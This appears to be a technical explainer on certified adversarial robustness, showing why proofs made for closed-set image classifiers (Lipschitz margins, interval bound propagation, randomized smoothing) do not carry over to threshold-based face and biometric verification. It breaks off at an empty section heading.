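# Certified robustness for identity verification: why guarantees made for closed-set classifiers do not carry over directly to open-set recognition

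## What a classifier decides and what a verification system decides

Research on certified robustness tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a machine-learning model's decision. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. The field is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Most certificates apply to closed-set classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. Identity-verification systems, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner or a border gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo, make a different kind of decision, usually about people who were absent from the training data.

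### Ten classes and one owner

Take a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, from airplane to truck. Its last layer outputs ten numbers, one per class, called logits. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, give the standard form: the logit for class j is fⱼ = Wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where h is the list of features that the earlier layers computed from the image, and Wⱼ and bⱼ are a weight vector and an offset learned for that class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit:

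ŷ(x) = argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x)

The classifier's decision depends only on the order of the logits. If "cat" scores 7.1 and the runner-up "dog" scores 5.3, the answer is "cat", as it would be if the scores were 2.1 and 0.3. The classifier also cannot reject an input. It assigns even a photograph of a teapot to one of the ten classes, because some logit is always the largest.

A phone that recognises its owner's face cannot work like this, because nobody knew who the owner would be when the manufacturer trained the network. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* describes the steps on an iPhone. The camera projects thousands of invisible dots to build a depth map of the face and also takes an infrared image. A neural network turns both into what Apple calls a mathematical representation, and the phone compares this with the representation it stored when the owner set up the feature, so it needs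 no output labelled with the owner's name. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the company developed the matching networks using over a billion images.

The general term for such a representation is an embedding, a vector that a network produces for an input, trained so that inputs of one identity lie close together. Storing a person's reference embedding is enrolment, the stored vector is the template, and the new input to be checked is the probe. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, compared four networks built specifically for faces, and all four output 512 numbers per image. Systems commonly rescale each embedding to length one, so that it becomes a point on a sphere and only its direction counts. The usual similarity score is then the cosine of the angle between probe and template. With e(x) for the rescaled embedding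 of image x and t for the template,

s(x, t) = e(x)·t = cos θ

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some authors use the squared distance between the two points instead. For vectors of length one it carries the same information, because ‖e(x) − t‖² = 2 − 2 s(x, t).

A verification system declares a match when the score is at or above a threshold that someone has chosen. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave each of 15 face models the threshold that maximized its accuracy on a test set. For ArcFace, a public model, the threshold on the benchmark Labeled Faces in the Wild was a squared distance of 1.432, which converts to a cosine of 0.284, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Two photographs can therefore count as the same person even when their vectors are that far apart. A threshold this loose can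 still distinguish people because unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions tend to be close to 90 degrees apart.

The outcome depends on the probe, the threshold and the stored template, and the template can also change over time. Face ID may use a new representation from a successful unlock for a limited number of later matches. If a match fails with a fairly high score and the user then enters the passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data.

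### Training with a layer that is later thrown away

Many recognition networks are nevertheless first trained as classifiers. The developer collects labelled images of many people, treats each person as a class, and trains the network to predict which person an image shows. Developers use this method because classification gives a strong training signal over many identities at once. The main alternative is to train on triplets, each made up of two images of one person and one of someone else, but this works well only if the developer picks informative triplets.

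*Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (Scagnetto, 2026) describes the procedure for heartbeat recordings, using the same training method as face systems. During training the network has a head, a last layer with one weight vector per training identity. The method rescales the embedding and these weight vectors to length one, so each logit is s·cos θⱼ, where s is a constant scale factor (not the similarity score) and θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector for identity j. For the correct identity y, it replaces the logit with s·cos(θᵧ + m), where m is a fixed angle called the margin. The embedding then has to be nearer to the correct class than to any other by at least m. After training, the developer deletes the head, which is of no use for new people because its outputs stand for the training identities, and keeps the part that computes embeddings.

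The margin is there because naming the training identities is easier than comparing strangers. *SphereFace Revived* (2021) explains that a classifier needs features that a boundary can separate, whereas comparing unknown people needs features with wide gaps between identities. In a small demonstration, *ArcFace* (2018) trained two-dimensional embeddings on eight people with around 1,500 images each. Ordinary training separated the eight people roughly but left ambiguity near the boundaries, while the angular margin opened a visible gap between neighbours.

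Under Liu and colleagues' ideal criterion, the largest distance between two images of the same person should be smaller than the smallest distance between images of two different people. *LVFace* (2025) states that this aim applies to test identities outside the training set. However, the procedure does not guarantee the gap for a face that the network has never processed. For example, in Scagnetto's results, accuracy reached about 100% on the training patients, but on a test set of about 20,000 other patients, the correct person came first in only 81.2% of searches.

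### Three decision rules

Suppose a system holds templates t₁, …, t_N, which form the gallery. The same similarity score s and threshold τ can serve three tasks.

- **Closed-set identification** assumes that the probe belongs to somebody in the gallery and returns the best match: î(x) = argmaxᵢ s(x, tᵢ).
- **Open-set identification** allows for strangers. It returns î(x) if maxᵢ s(x, tᵢ) ≥ τ, and "none of them" otherwise.
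- **Identity verification** checks one claimed identity c. It accepts if s(x, t_c) ≥ τ and rejects otherwise.

Closed-set identification uses the classifier's rule, with templates in place of class weights. Verification compares a single score with a threshold, without ranking it against other identities. In open-set identification, the correct template must score highest and also pass the threshold. Liu and colleagues describe this search as verification repeated against every identity in the gallery.

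Authors use "closed-set" in two senses. Liu and colleagues mean that all test identities appeared in the training set, while Scagnetto means that every probe has a template in the gallery. A company door that recognises only enrolled staff could be closed in the gallery sense and open in the training sense. A phone that verifies its owner is open in both senses, because strangers may try to unlock it and its network was never trained on the owner.

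Searching a gallery is harder than checking one claim. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, explains that a search for someone who is not enrolled correctly returns nobody only if all N templates score low. NIST's evaluation used a gallery of 727,975 images. If each comparison had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about half of all searches for strangers in a gallery that size would return somebody. Real comparisons are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

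### Two error rates and one threshold

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Here is an invented test with ten pairs of each kind:

| Pairs | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Same person | 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41, 0.33, 0.22 |
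| Different people | 0.44, 0.36, 0.29, 0.21, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03, −0.02, −0.06 |

Moving the threshold through these scores gives the following rates:

| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 2 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 40% |

At 0.35 the two rates are both 20%. This is the equal error rate, which is convenient for comparing systems, but few operators would run a system at that setting. A bank would rather turn away some customers than admit an impostor, so it sets a low false match rate and accepts more false non-matches. In Scagnetto's test the equal error rate was 2.53%, but the system missed 9.2% of true matches when the false match rate was one in a thousand, and 18% when it was one in ten thousand. Good face systems do much better. Biometric Update's *Iris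 ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that even the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed just 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

NIST warns against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match. Developers choose their own score scales, so a threshold set for one algorithm or version is not meaningful for another.

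Face verification error rates describe people who present their own faces. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in 1,000,000. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and the phone asks for a passcode after five failed attempts. Apple's estimate does not cover an attacker who can alter the input, because that attacker will search for the rare image that gets through.

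### Altering the input

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ added to an input x in order to produce a wrong decision. Researchers need a measure of its size, and a common choice is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length of the change:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A colour face image of 112 by 112 pixels consists of 37,632 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If the levels are scaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting every number by one level produces a change with an L2 norm of about 0.76, which no one would see. An attacker could also produce a change with the same norm by altering one number in one pixel, or by concentrating the change around the eyes.

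An attacker can have two goals against a verification system. Evasion, which Yang and colleagues call dodging, starts from a true match and lowers the score, so that s(x, t) ≥ τ but s(x + δ, t) < τ. Impersonation starts from images of two different people and raises the score, so that s(x, t) < τ but s(x + δ, t) ≥ τ. Yang and colleagues formulate both attacks as searches, among all images within a distance ε of the original, for the one whose embedding is farthest from the reference (for evasion) or nearest to it (for impersonation).

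Recognition systems remain vulnerable to such attacks. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) reports a competition in which teams submitted models meant to withstand altered images. The organisers crafted the attacks on a separate public model, without access to the submissions, and ran 44,000 evasion and 220,000 impersonation attempts. The winning entry blurred each image slightly before computing its embedding. Its equal error rate rose from 4.11% on clean images to 25.93% under attack, and 30.84% of the attacks succeeded.

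Those averages combine two different kinds of attack. Two of the four methods visibly damaged the image, one by laying a grid of black lines over the face and the other by corrupting the most significant bits of the pixel values. They defeated the winner in 71% and 82% of evasion attempts. The other two methods computed their changes from the surrogate model's gradients and are closer to the small perturbations that certificates address. They succeeded in 41% and 14% of evasion attempts, and in 20% and 6% of impersonation attempts. These were also competition entries, and a clean error rate of 4% is weak by commercial standards.

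In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial system, Amazon's Rekognition, by reconstructing face images from the similarity scores it returned. With 100 queries per target, 92.8% of their images passed at a confidence threshold of 99, the setting recommended for law enforcement. The attack builds a whole new face, so a limit on pixel changes would not apply to it. Such a limit also would not apply to the attack in *StyleAT*, where Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to vary features such as age and pose until face models stopped matching the person.

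### What a certificate promises

Testing can make a weak defence look sound. The winning blur's best result was a 6% success rate for one kind of impersonation, but a grid of black lines defeats it. An attack can prove that a harmful change of a certain size exists by finding one, but a failed attack proves very little because a better search might have succeeded.

A certificate works from the other side. For a decision rule D and an input x, it supplies a number r, the certified radius, with the guarantee that

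D(x + δ) = D(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r

In verification, D also depends on the template and the threshold, which must stay fixed for the statement to hold. "Every δ" includes changes that no one yet knows how to compute. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, describe a game in which the adversary receives the image, runs every attack algorithm with unlimited computing power, and still fails.

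A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a phone wrongly accepts a stranger, a certificate for that input only proves that the phone would still accept the stranger after small changes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system decides correctly and for which the certified radius exceeds a stated size. Paik and colleagues note that researchers typically obtain the radius by working out how far a perturbation can move the logits, but a face recognition network in use has no logits.

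## Certificates for classifiers, from 2018 to now

One way to bound how far a small change in the image can move a classifier's logits is to find a single number that limits the sensitivity of the whole network, called a Lipschitz constant. For a network F that turns an image x into a list of logits F(x), L is a Lipschitz constant if

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every image x and every change δ. If L is 10, a change of length 0.1 in the image moves the list of logits by a distance of at most 1.

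### From a margin to a radius

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this inequality to certify individual predictions. The certificate depends on the margin M, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits.

Suppose class a has the highest logit and b is any other class. A perturbation moves the whole list of logits by some distance D, which is at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap between a and b shrinks the most if a's logit falls, b's logit rises by the same amount, and all the others stay where they are. Each of the two then moves by D/√2, because (D/√2)² + (D/√2)² = D². Together they close the gap by √2·D. Class a therefore stays ahead as long as √2·L‖δ‖₂ is smaller than M, and the certified radius is

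r = M / (√2·L)

If "cat" scores 7.1 and "dog" scores 5.3, the margin is 1.8. With L = 1 the radius is 1.27, and with L = 10 it is 0.13.

The proof depends on the fixed list of classes through M, which compares the winning class's logit with the highest logit among its rivals. This comparison is possible because the network computes a logit for every class that could win. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a second version, which they used in their experiments. In this version, a perturbation δ can change the gap between the logits of classes a and b by at most L′‖wₐ − w_b‖₂‖δ‖₂, where L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its last layer and wₐ and w_b are the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes. The developer of a recognition system deletes these weight vectors after training.

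In practice, a small L is hard to find. Computing the smallest valid value is intractable for large networks, so Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate an upper bound layer by layer. They multiply the constants of consecutive layers and add the constants of branches whose outputs are summed. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, which they estimate with a short iterative calculation.

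The product can be far too large, because ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024 even if no single change doubles at every layer. On a small network with ordinary training, the computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. They therefore built the certificate into training by adding √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss, so that the loss is low only if the network's margin would survive a perturbation of length c. After this training, the bound was 1.42 times the steepest slope found, and the median radius rose to 1.02.

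The problem returned with a deeper network. On photographs of house numbers, the same training gave a 16-layer network a median radius of only about 0.03 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4%.

Later designers dealt with this by giving every layer a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a recent architecture of this kind. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they can rotate or reflect a vector but cannot change its length. Between these matrices, the network shifts some features to neighbouring positions and takes absolute values, and neither operation can increase a distance. Earlier designs had to construct orthogonal matrices from other parameters during training, which took a lot of computation for large models. Hu and colleagues instead adjust the matrices in steps that keep them orthogonal, with small corrections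 for rounding, and they trained models with up to two billion parameters.

These networks still need the class list. For N classes, Hu and colleagues compare the predicted class with each of the other N − 1, compute a radius for each comparison, and report the smallest.

### Following an interval through the layers

A Lipschitz constant of this kind must hold for all images, but a certificate only needs to cover the surroundings of one. Bound propagation starts from a single image and tracks the range of values each number inside the network could take. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that even the simplest version works well if the developer trains the network for it.

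Work in this family mostly measures a perturbation by its L∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value. A limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in the image by up to eight of its 256 levels.

In a made-up example, a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first layer computes two weighted sums and then replaces negative results with zero, a step called ReLU. To find how much a weighted sum can change, we multiply each input's possible change by the absolute value of its weight and add the results. For 2x₁ − x₂, this gives 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 in either direction.

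| Quantity | Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| −x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| h₁, the first sum after ReLU | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| h₂, the second sum after ReLU | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the last layer computes the three logits A = 2h₁ + h₂, B = h₁ + h₂ and C = h₂. On the original input they are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2, so A wins. Under attack, A can range from 1.0 to 2.7, B from 0.5 to 1.6, and C from 0 to 0.5. C can never win because A's lowest value is above C's highest, but it is below B's highest, so these ranges do not rule out a win for B.

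In fact B cannot win either, because A − B equals h₁, which is never below 0.5. The separate ranges do not show this because A's minimum occurs when h₂ is 0 and B's maximum occurs when h₂ is 0.5, and h₂ cannot have both values at once. Gowal and colleagues avoid this overestimate by merging the last layer with the comparison and bounding A − B directly. The same kind of overestimate occurs between hidden layers, where it grows with depth.

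The list of classes determines which comparisons a certificate needs. For a ten-class network there are nine, between the score of the correct class and the score of each other class. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which uses a refinement called CROWN-IBP, still counts an image as certified only if the lower bound on each of these score differences is positive.

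Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so developers can do it at every training step. Gowal and colleagues trained on the worst-case logits, with the correct class at its lowest value and all others at their highest, and gradually raised the allowed perturbation from zero. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, they certified 32.0% of test images for perturbations up to 8/255, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier method. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, they certified 6.1% at 1/255.

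Other programs search for an exact answer, either proving that no harmful change exists or finding one, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Current tools use quick bounds to shorten this search. A network can resist attacks even when these tools cannot prove that it is robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images. At 8/255, it classified 42.0% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Their certification tool could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

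Melis and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the first one's class probabilities on attacked images while keeping its interval bounds tight. The second network withstood AutoAttack on 36.7% of images and was provably robust on 35.8%, so almost all of its robustness was proved. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was 53.7%, about 20 points below the first network's.

Progress at this radius has been slow. The 2026 figure of 35.8% is less than four points above the 2018 result, and a later rerun of plain interval training reached 35.3%. SortNet, a specialised 1-Lipschitz network, achieves 40.4%. The gains are larger for smaller perturbations. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues certified 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 56.0% for plain interval training.

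### Votes under random noise

Both methods so far require detailed knowledge of the network's layers. Randomized smoothing requires only the ability to run the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new one from its votes:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

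Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would give most often to noisy copies of x.

Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

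Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to a z-value. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

With only two outcomes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The proof of the two-outcome case asks how much damage a shift can do. All that is known about f is that it answers A on a share pA of the noisy copies around x. An attacker moves the centre of this cloud of copies by δ. Among all classifiers that fit the known fact, the one that loses the most A votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of A votes after the shift is

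Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half until ‖δ‖₂ reaches σΦ⁻¹(pA). Any other classifier with the same pA, however complicated, keeps at least as many votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. Earlier papers on smoothing had given smaller radii for the same probabilities.

For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

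1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

To reach a lower bound of 0.99, A needs about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. The radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, because the lower bound is only 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

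The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97, compared with a certified radius of 0.58. A network trained only on clean images handles such noise badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

At this confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and add that a lower failure rate would require many more samples. The second point seems overstated, because reducing the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 samples lowers the ceiling on the radius at σ = 0.25 only from 0.95 to 0.91.

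Computing time is a stronger objection. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

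An attacker can also exploit abstention. The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but the system in use estimates that vote from a sample. Although a perturbation inside the certified radius cannot change the winner of the ideal vote, it can bring the vote so close to a tie that a sample of normal size does not settle it, and the system abstains.

In this method, the classifier assigns each noisy copy of the input to one of the known classes, and the radius depends on how far the probability of the top class, pA, is above that of the runner-up. The sampling procedure simplifies this by treating all the other classes as a single runner-up with probability 1 − pA, which can make the radius smaller than the full formula allows. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.6 and a runner-up probability of 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.14, while the simplified one gives 0.06.

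### A version of the proof without classes

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, found a second route to the same radius. Take any function h that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Their lemma states that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ:

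|Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂/σ

The worst case in the proof is again a function that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Among all functions with the same average at x, this function's average changes fastest. Its Φ⁻¹(ĥ) changes at a rate of exactly 1/σ when the image moves straight towards the boundary.

To derive Cohen and colleagues' formula, let h be 1 when the base classifier returns A and 0 otherwise, so that ĥ(x) = pA. The same construction for B gives pB. A perturbation δ can then lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. B can therefore become as likely as A only if 2‖δ‖₂/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the radius.

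The lemma is more general because h can be any score between 0 and 1, so it requires no vote, list of classes or runner-up. The lemma also bounds the average score itself, whereas the class-vote theorem only guarantees that the winner stays the same. For example, if the average is 0.99 and σ is 0.25, then after any perturbation of length 0.2 the average is still at least Φ(2.33 − 0.8), or about 0.94.

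The cut-off can therefore be any value, not just one half. If a system accepts when the average score is at least t, an accepted input has a certified radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(t)). With σ = 0.25 and an average of 0.99, this is 0.58 for t = 0.5 and 0.26 for t = 0.9. The same argument applies to rejections, so with the same σ, an average of 0.2 stays below 0.5 for every perturbation shorter than 0.21. In practice, a score between 0 and 1 needs a different confidence bound from the one used for counting votes. The guarantee covers the averaged score, not the original one.

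Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound on ĥ itself, without Φ⁻¹, but for a classifier it never certifies a radius above about 0.63σ, even if every vote is for the same class. The Φ⁻¹ form has no such limit, because an average close to 1 can only fall slowly at first as the input changes.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used the Lipschitz argument to choose a different σ for each image, which is hard to do with the original style of proof. Their theorem only requires σ to stay constant within the certified radius. One smoothed model selects the noise level and certifies that nearby images would get the same level. A second smoothed model classifies the image with that noise, and the final certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. Each step gets half of the allowed failure probability. They also had their proofs checked by computer in the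 proof language Lean.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could certify a useful share of full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Salman and colleagues raised the share at 0.5 to 56% by training the base classifier on perturbations designed to fool the smoothed classifier.

The next large gain came from better denoising. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, and then through a standard classifier. This gave a certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of 0.5 without training anything new. *DensePure* (2022) added a vote over several denoised versions of each copy and reported 77.8%.

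| Work | Method | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing | 49% | 37% |
| Salman and colleagues | Smoothing, adversarial training | 56% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | Smoothing, diffusion denoiser | 71% | – |
| *DensePure* | Smoothing, repeated denoising | 77.8% | 67.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Smoothing, noise level chosen per image | 60.6% | 48.0% |
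| Hu and colleagues | 1-Lipschitz network | – | 22.4% |

The smoothing results are hard to compare across papers. For Carlini and colleagues' method with σ = 0.5, *DensePure* reports certified accuracy of 71.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 59.8% at 1.0, while Sun and colleagues report 64.4% and 52.4%. Because certification takes so much computation, researchers usually certify at most 1,000 test images, and Cohen and colleagues used 500. With 500 images, the margin of error from sampling alone is about four points.

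Sun and colleagues' per-image noise is also a limited advance on ImageNet. At each radius from 0.5 to 1.5 in their own table, it beats the previous method that varies the noise, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does slightly better. Their system can also certify some images at a radius of 2.0, where the fixed setting certifies none.

The 1-Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 reaches 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. The previous Lipschitz model in their comparison reached 14.2%, but both results are below what smoothing achieved in 2019. The new network's accuracy on unaltered images is also low, at 41.0%. For a smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, they trained a separate model that reaches 41.2% certified accuracy, only half a point more than an earlier network trained with additional generated images. The advantage of these models over smoothing is that their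 certificates have no failure probability and need one run of the network instead of thousands.

The two approaches are much closer on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues' largest model, trained with generated images, certifies 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. Sun and colleagues measured 57.0% for denoised smoothing at a radius of 0.5.

All these radii are small in visual terms. In a 224 by 224 colour image, shifting every value by one level produces a perturbation of length 1.52.

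## Why a classifier's certificate does not cover a match decision

Certificates for classifiers all end with a comparison of logits or votes between classes. A recognition system instead compares a similarity score with a threshold, so the classifier proof fails in several places.

### No logits for new people

Someone who enrols after training has no logit, so there is no logit difference to compute. Paik and colleagues say this is why certification methods for image classification cannot be used for face recognition. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about smoothing, whose proof relies on a fixed number of class probabilities.

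A developer could keep the classification head used in training and certify its output. For a new face, the certificate would prove that small changes to the image never change which training person the network labels it as. This is of little use for verification, because a stable training label does not imply a stable match. The network may give two strangers the same label, and it may give two photographs of one stranger different labels.

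An embedding also has no correct value for a proof to refer to. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains this for perceptual hashing, which online platforms use to find copies of known illegal images. A perceptual hash is a short code, computed so that similar images get similar codes. The code for any one image can be arbitrary, because only the distances between codes matter. Face embeddings have the same property. Rotating all embeddings and templates together would change nearly every number in them but no similarity score, so no single coordinate can take over the role of a logit.

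### Two inputs and two kinds of error

A match decision depends on both the probe and the template, so a guarantee applies only to a specific pair of the two. The same photograph may score far above the threshold against its owner's template and just below it against someone else's. A small change to the image could then reverse the second decision without affecting the first.

The attacker may also control the reference image. A passport applicant who supplies the photograph, for example, chooses the image that border gates will use for years. This is like letting the attacker edit the weights of a classifier's last layer, which the standard proof does not allow. *LipSim* (2023), a certified measure of how alike two images look, gives bounds for changes to the reference image. If the attacker changes both images and the network never enlarges distances, changes of length a and b can alter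 the distance between the two embeddings by up to a + b.

A classifier has one robustness goal, keeping the right label. Yang, Liu and colleagues need two, because an altered copy must still match its original (no evasion) and different images must stay apart (no collision). These goals conflict, since a network that gave every image the same code would be perfectly safe from evasion but would match every image with every other. They therefore report a certified rate for each goal and train with a separate penalty for each kind of error. For changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the model from Yang, Liu and colleagues was certifiably safe from evasion on 100% of images and from collision on 95%. For a model trained only on attacked images, the rates were 0.01% and 0%. This difference is weak evidence about pairs as such, since classifiers trained only on attacked images are also very hard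 to certify.

The certified accuracy reported for match decisions also depends on which pairs the researchers pick. A test set of 1,000 images gives 1,000 classifier decisions but 499,500 possible pairs.

### A threshold instead of a runner-up

Suppose two people have enrolled, and their templates t₁ and t₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. A stranger's embedding z has inner products z·t₁ = 0.25 and z·t₂ = −0.10. The threshold is 0.30, so the system correctly rejects the stranger.

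The classifier's certificate treats the two templates as classes and depends on the gap between their scores, which is 0.35. Shifting the embedding by a vector v changes the gap by v·(t₁ − t₂), which is at most √2‖v‖ in magnitude because t₁ − t₂ has length √2. The nearest template therefore remains t₁ for every shift shorter than 0.35/√2, or about 0.247.

However, a shift of only 0.05 in the direction of t₁ raises the first score to 0.30, and the system accepts the stranger as person 1.

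| Length of the shift | Highest possible score against t₁ | Nearest template | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | t₁ | Reject |
| 0.04 | 0.29 | Certainly t₁ | Certainly reject |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | Certainly t₁ | May accept |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | Certainly t₁ | May accept |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | May be t₂ | May accept |

The classifier's certificate is correct, but it is about five times too large for a match decision because it concerns the ranking of the templates, which an attacker doesn't need to change. The proof subtracts one logit from another, so a change that raises both by the same amount cancels out. The change does not cancel in a match decision, which compares a score with a constant threshold. Adding 0.05 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but cause the system to accept the stranger.

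The relevant margin is the distance from the score to the threshold, which is 0.05 for the stranger. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) contains a computer-checked version of this argument for document search, where a system retrieves a document if its embedding scores high enough against the query. When the document's embedding has length one, the score cannot change by more than the query's embedding moves, so the decision holds as long as the margin is larger than that movement.

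The nearest-template certificate can also be much too small. A probe that scores 0.70 against t₁ and 0.68 against t₂ has a nearest-template radius of 0.014, but if the person claims to be person 1, the score is 0.40 above the threshold. In a one-to-one check, there may be no second template. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) state in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* that their method cannot certify speaker verification because it computes a radius from the two templates closest to a voice recording.

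*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.11 for the scores of different-person pairs on four standard face models. If these scores are normally distributed around zero, about one stranger in a hundred scores 0.25 or more against a given template. An attacker who can choose among a few hundred faces would start with one of these strangers, and would then need to shift the score by less than half a standard deviation.

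### Scaling to unit length

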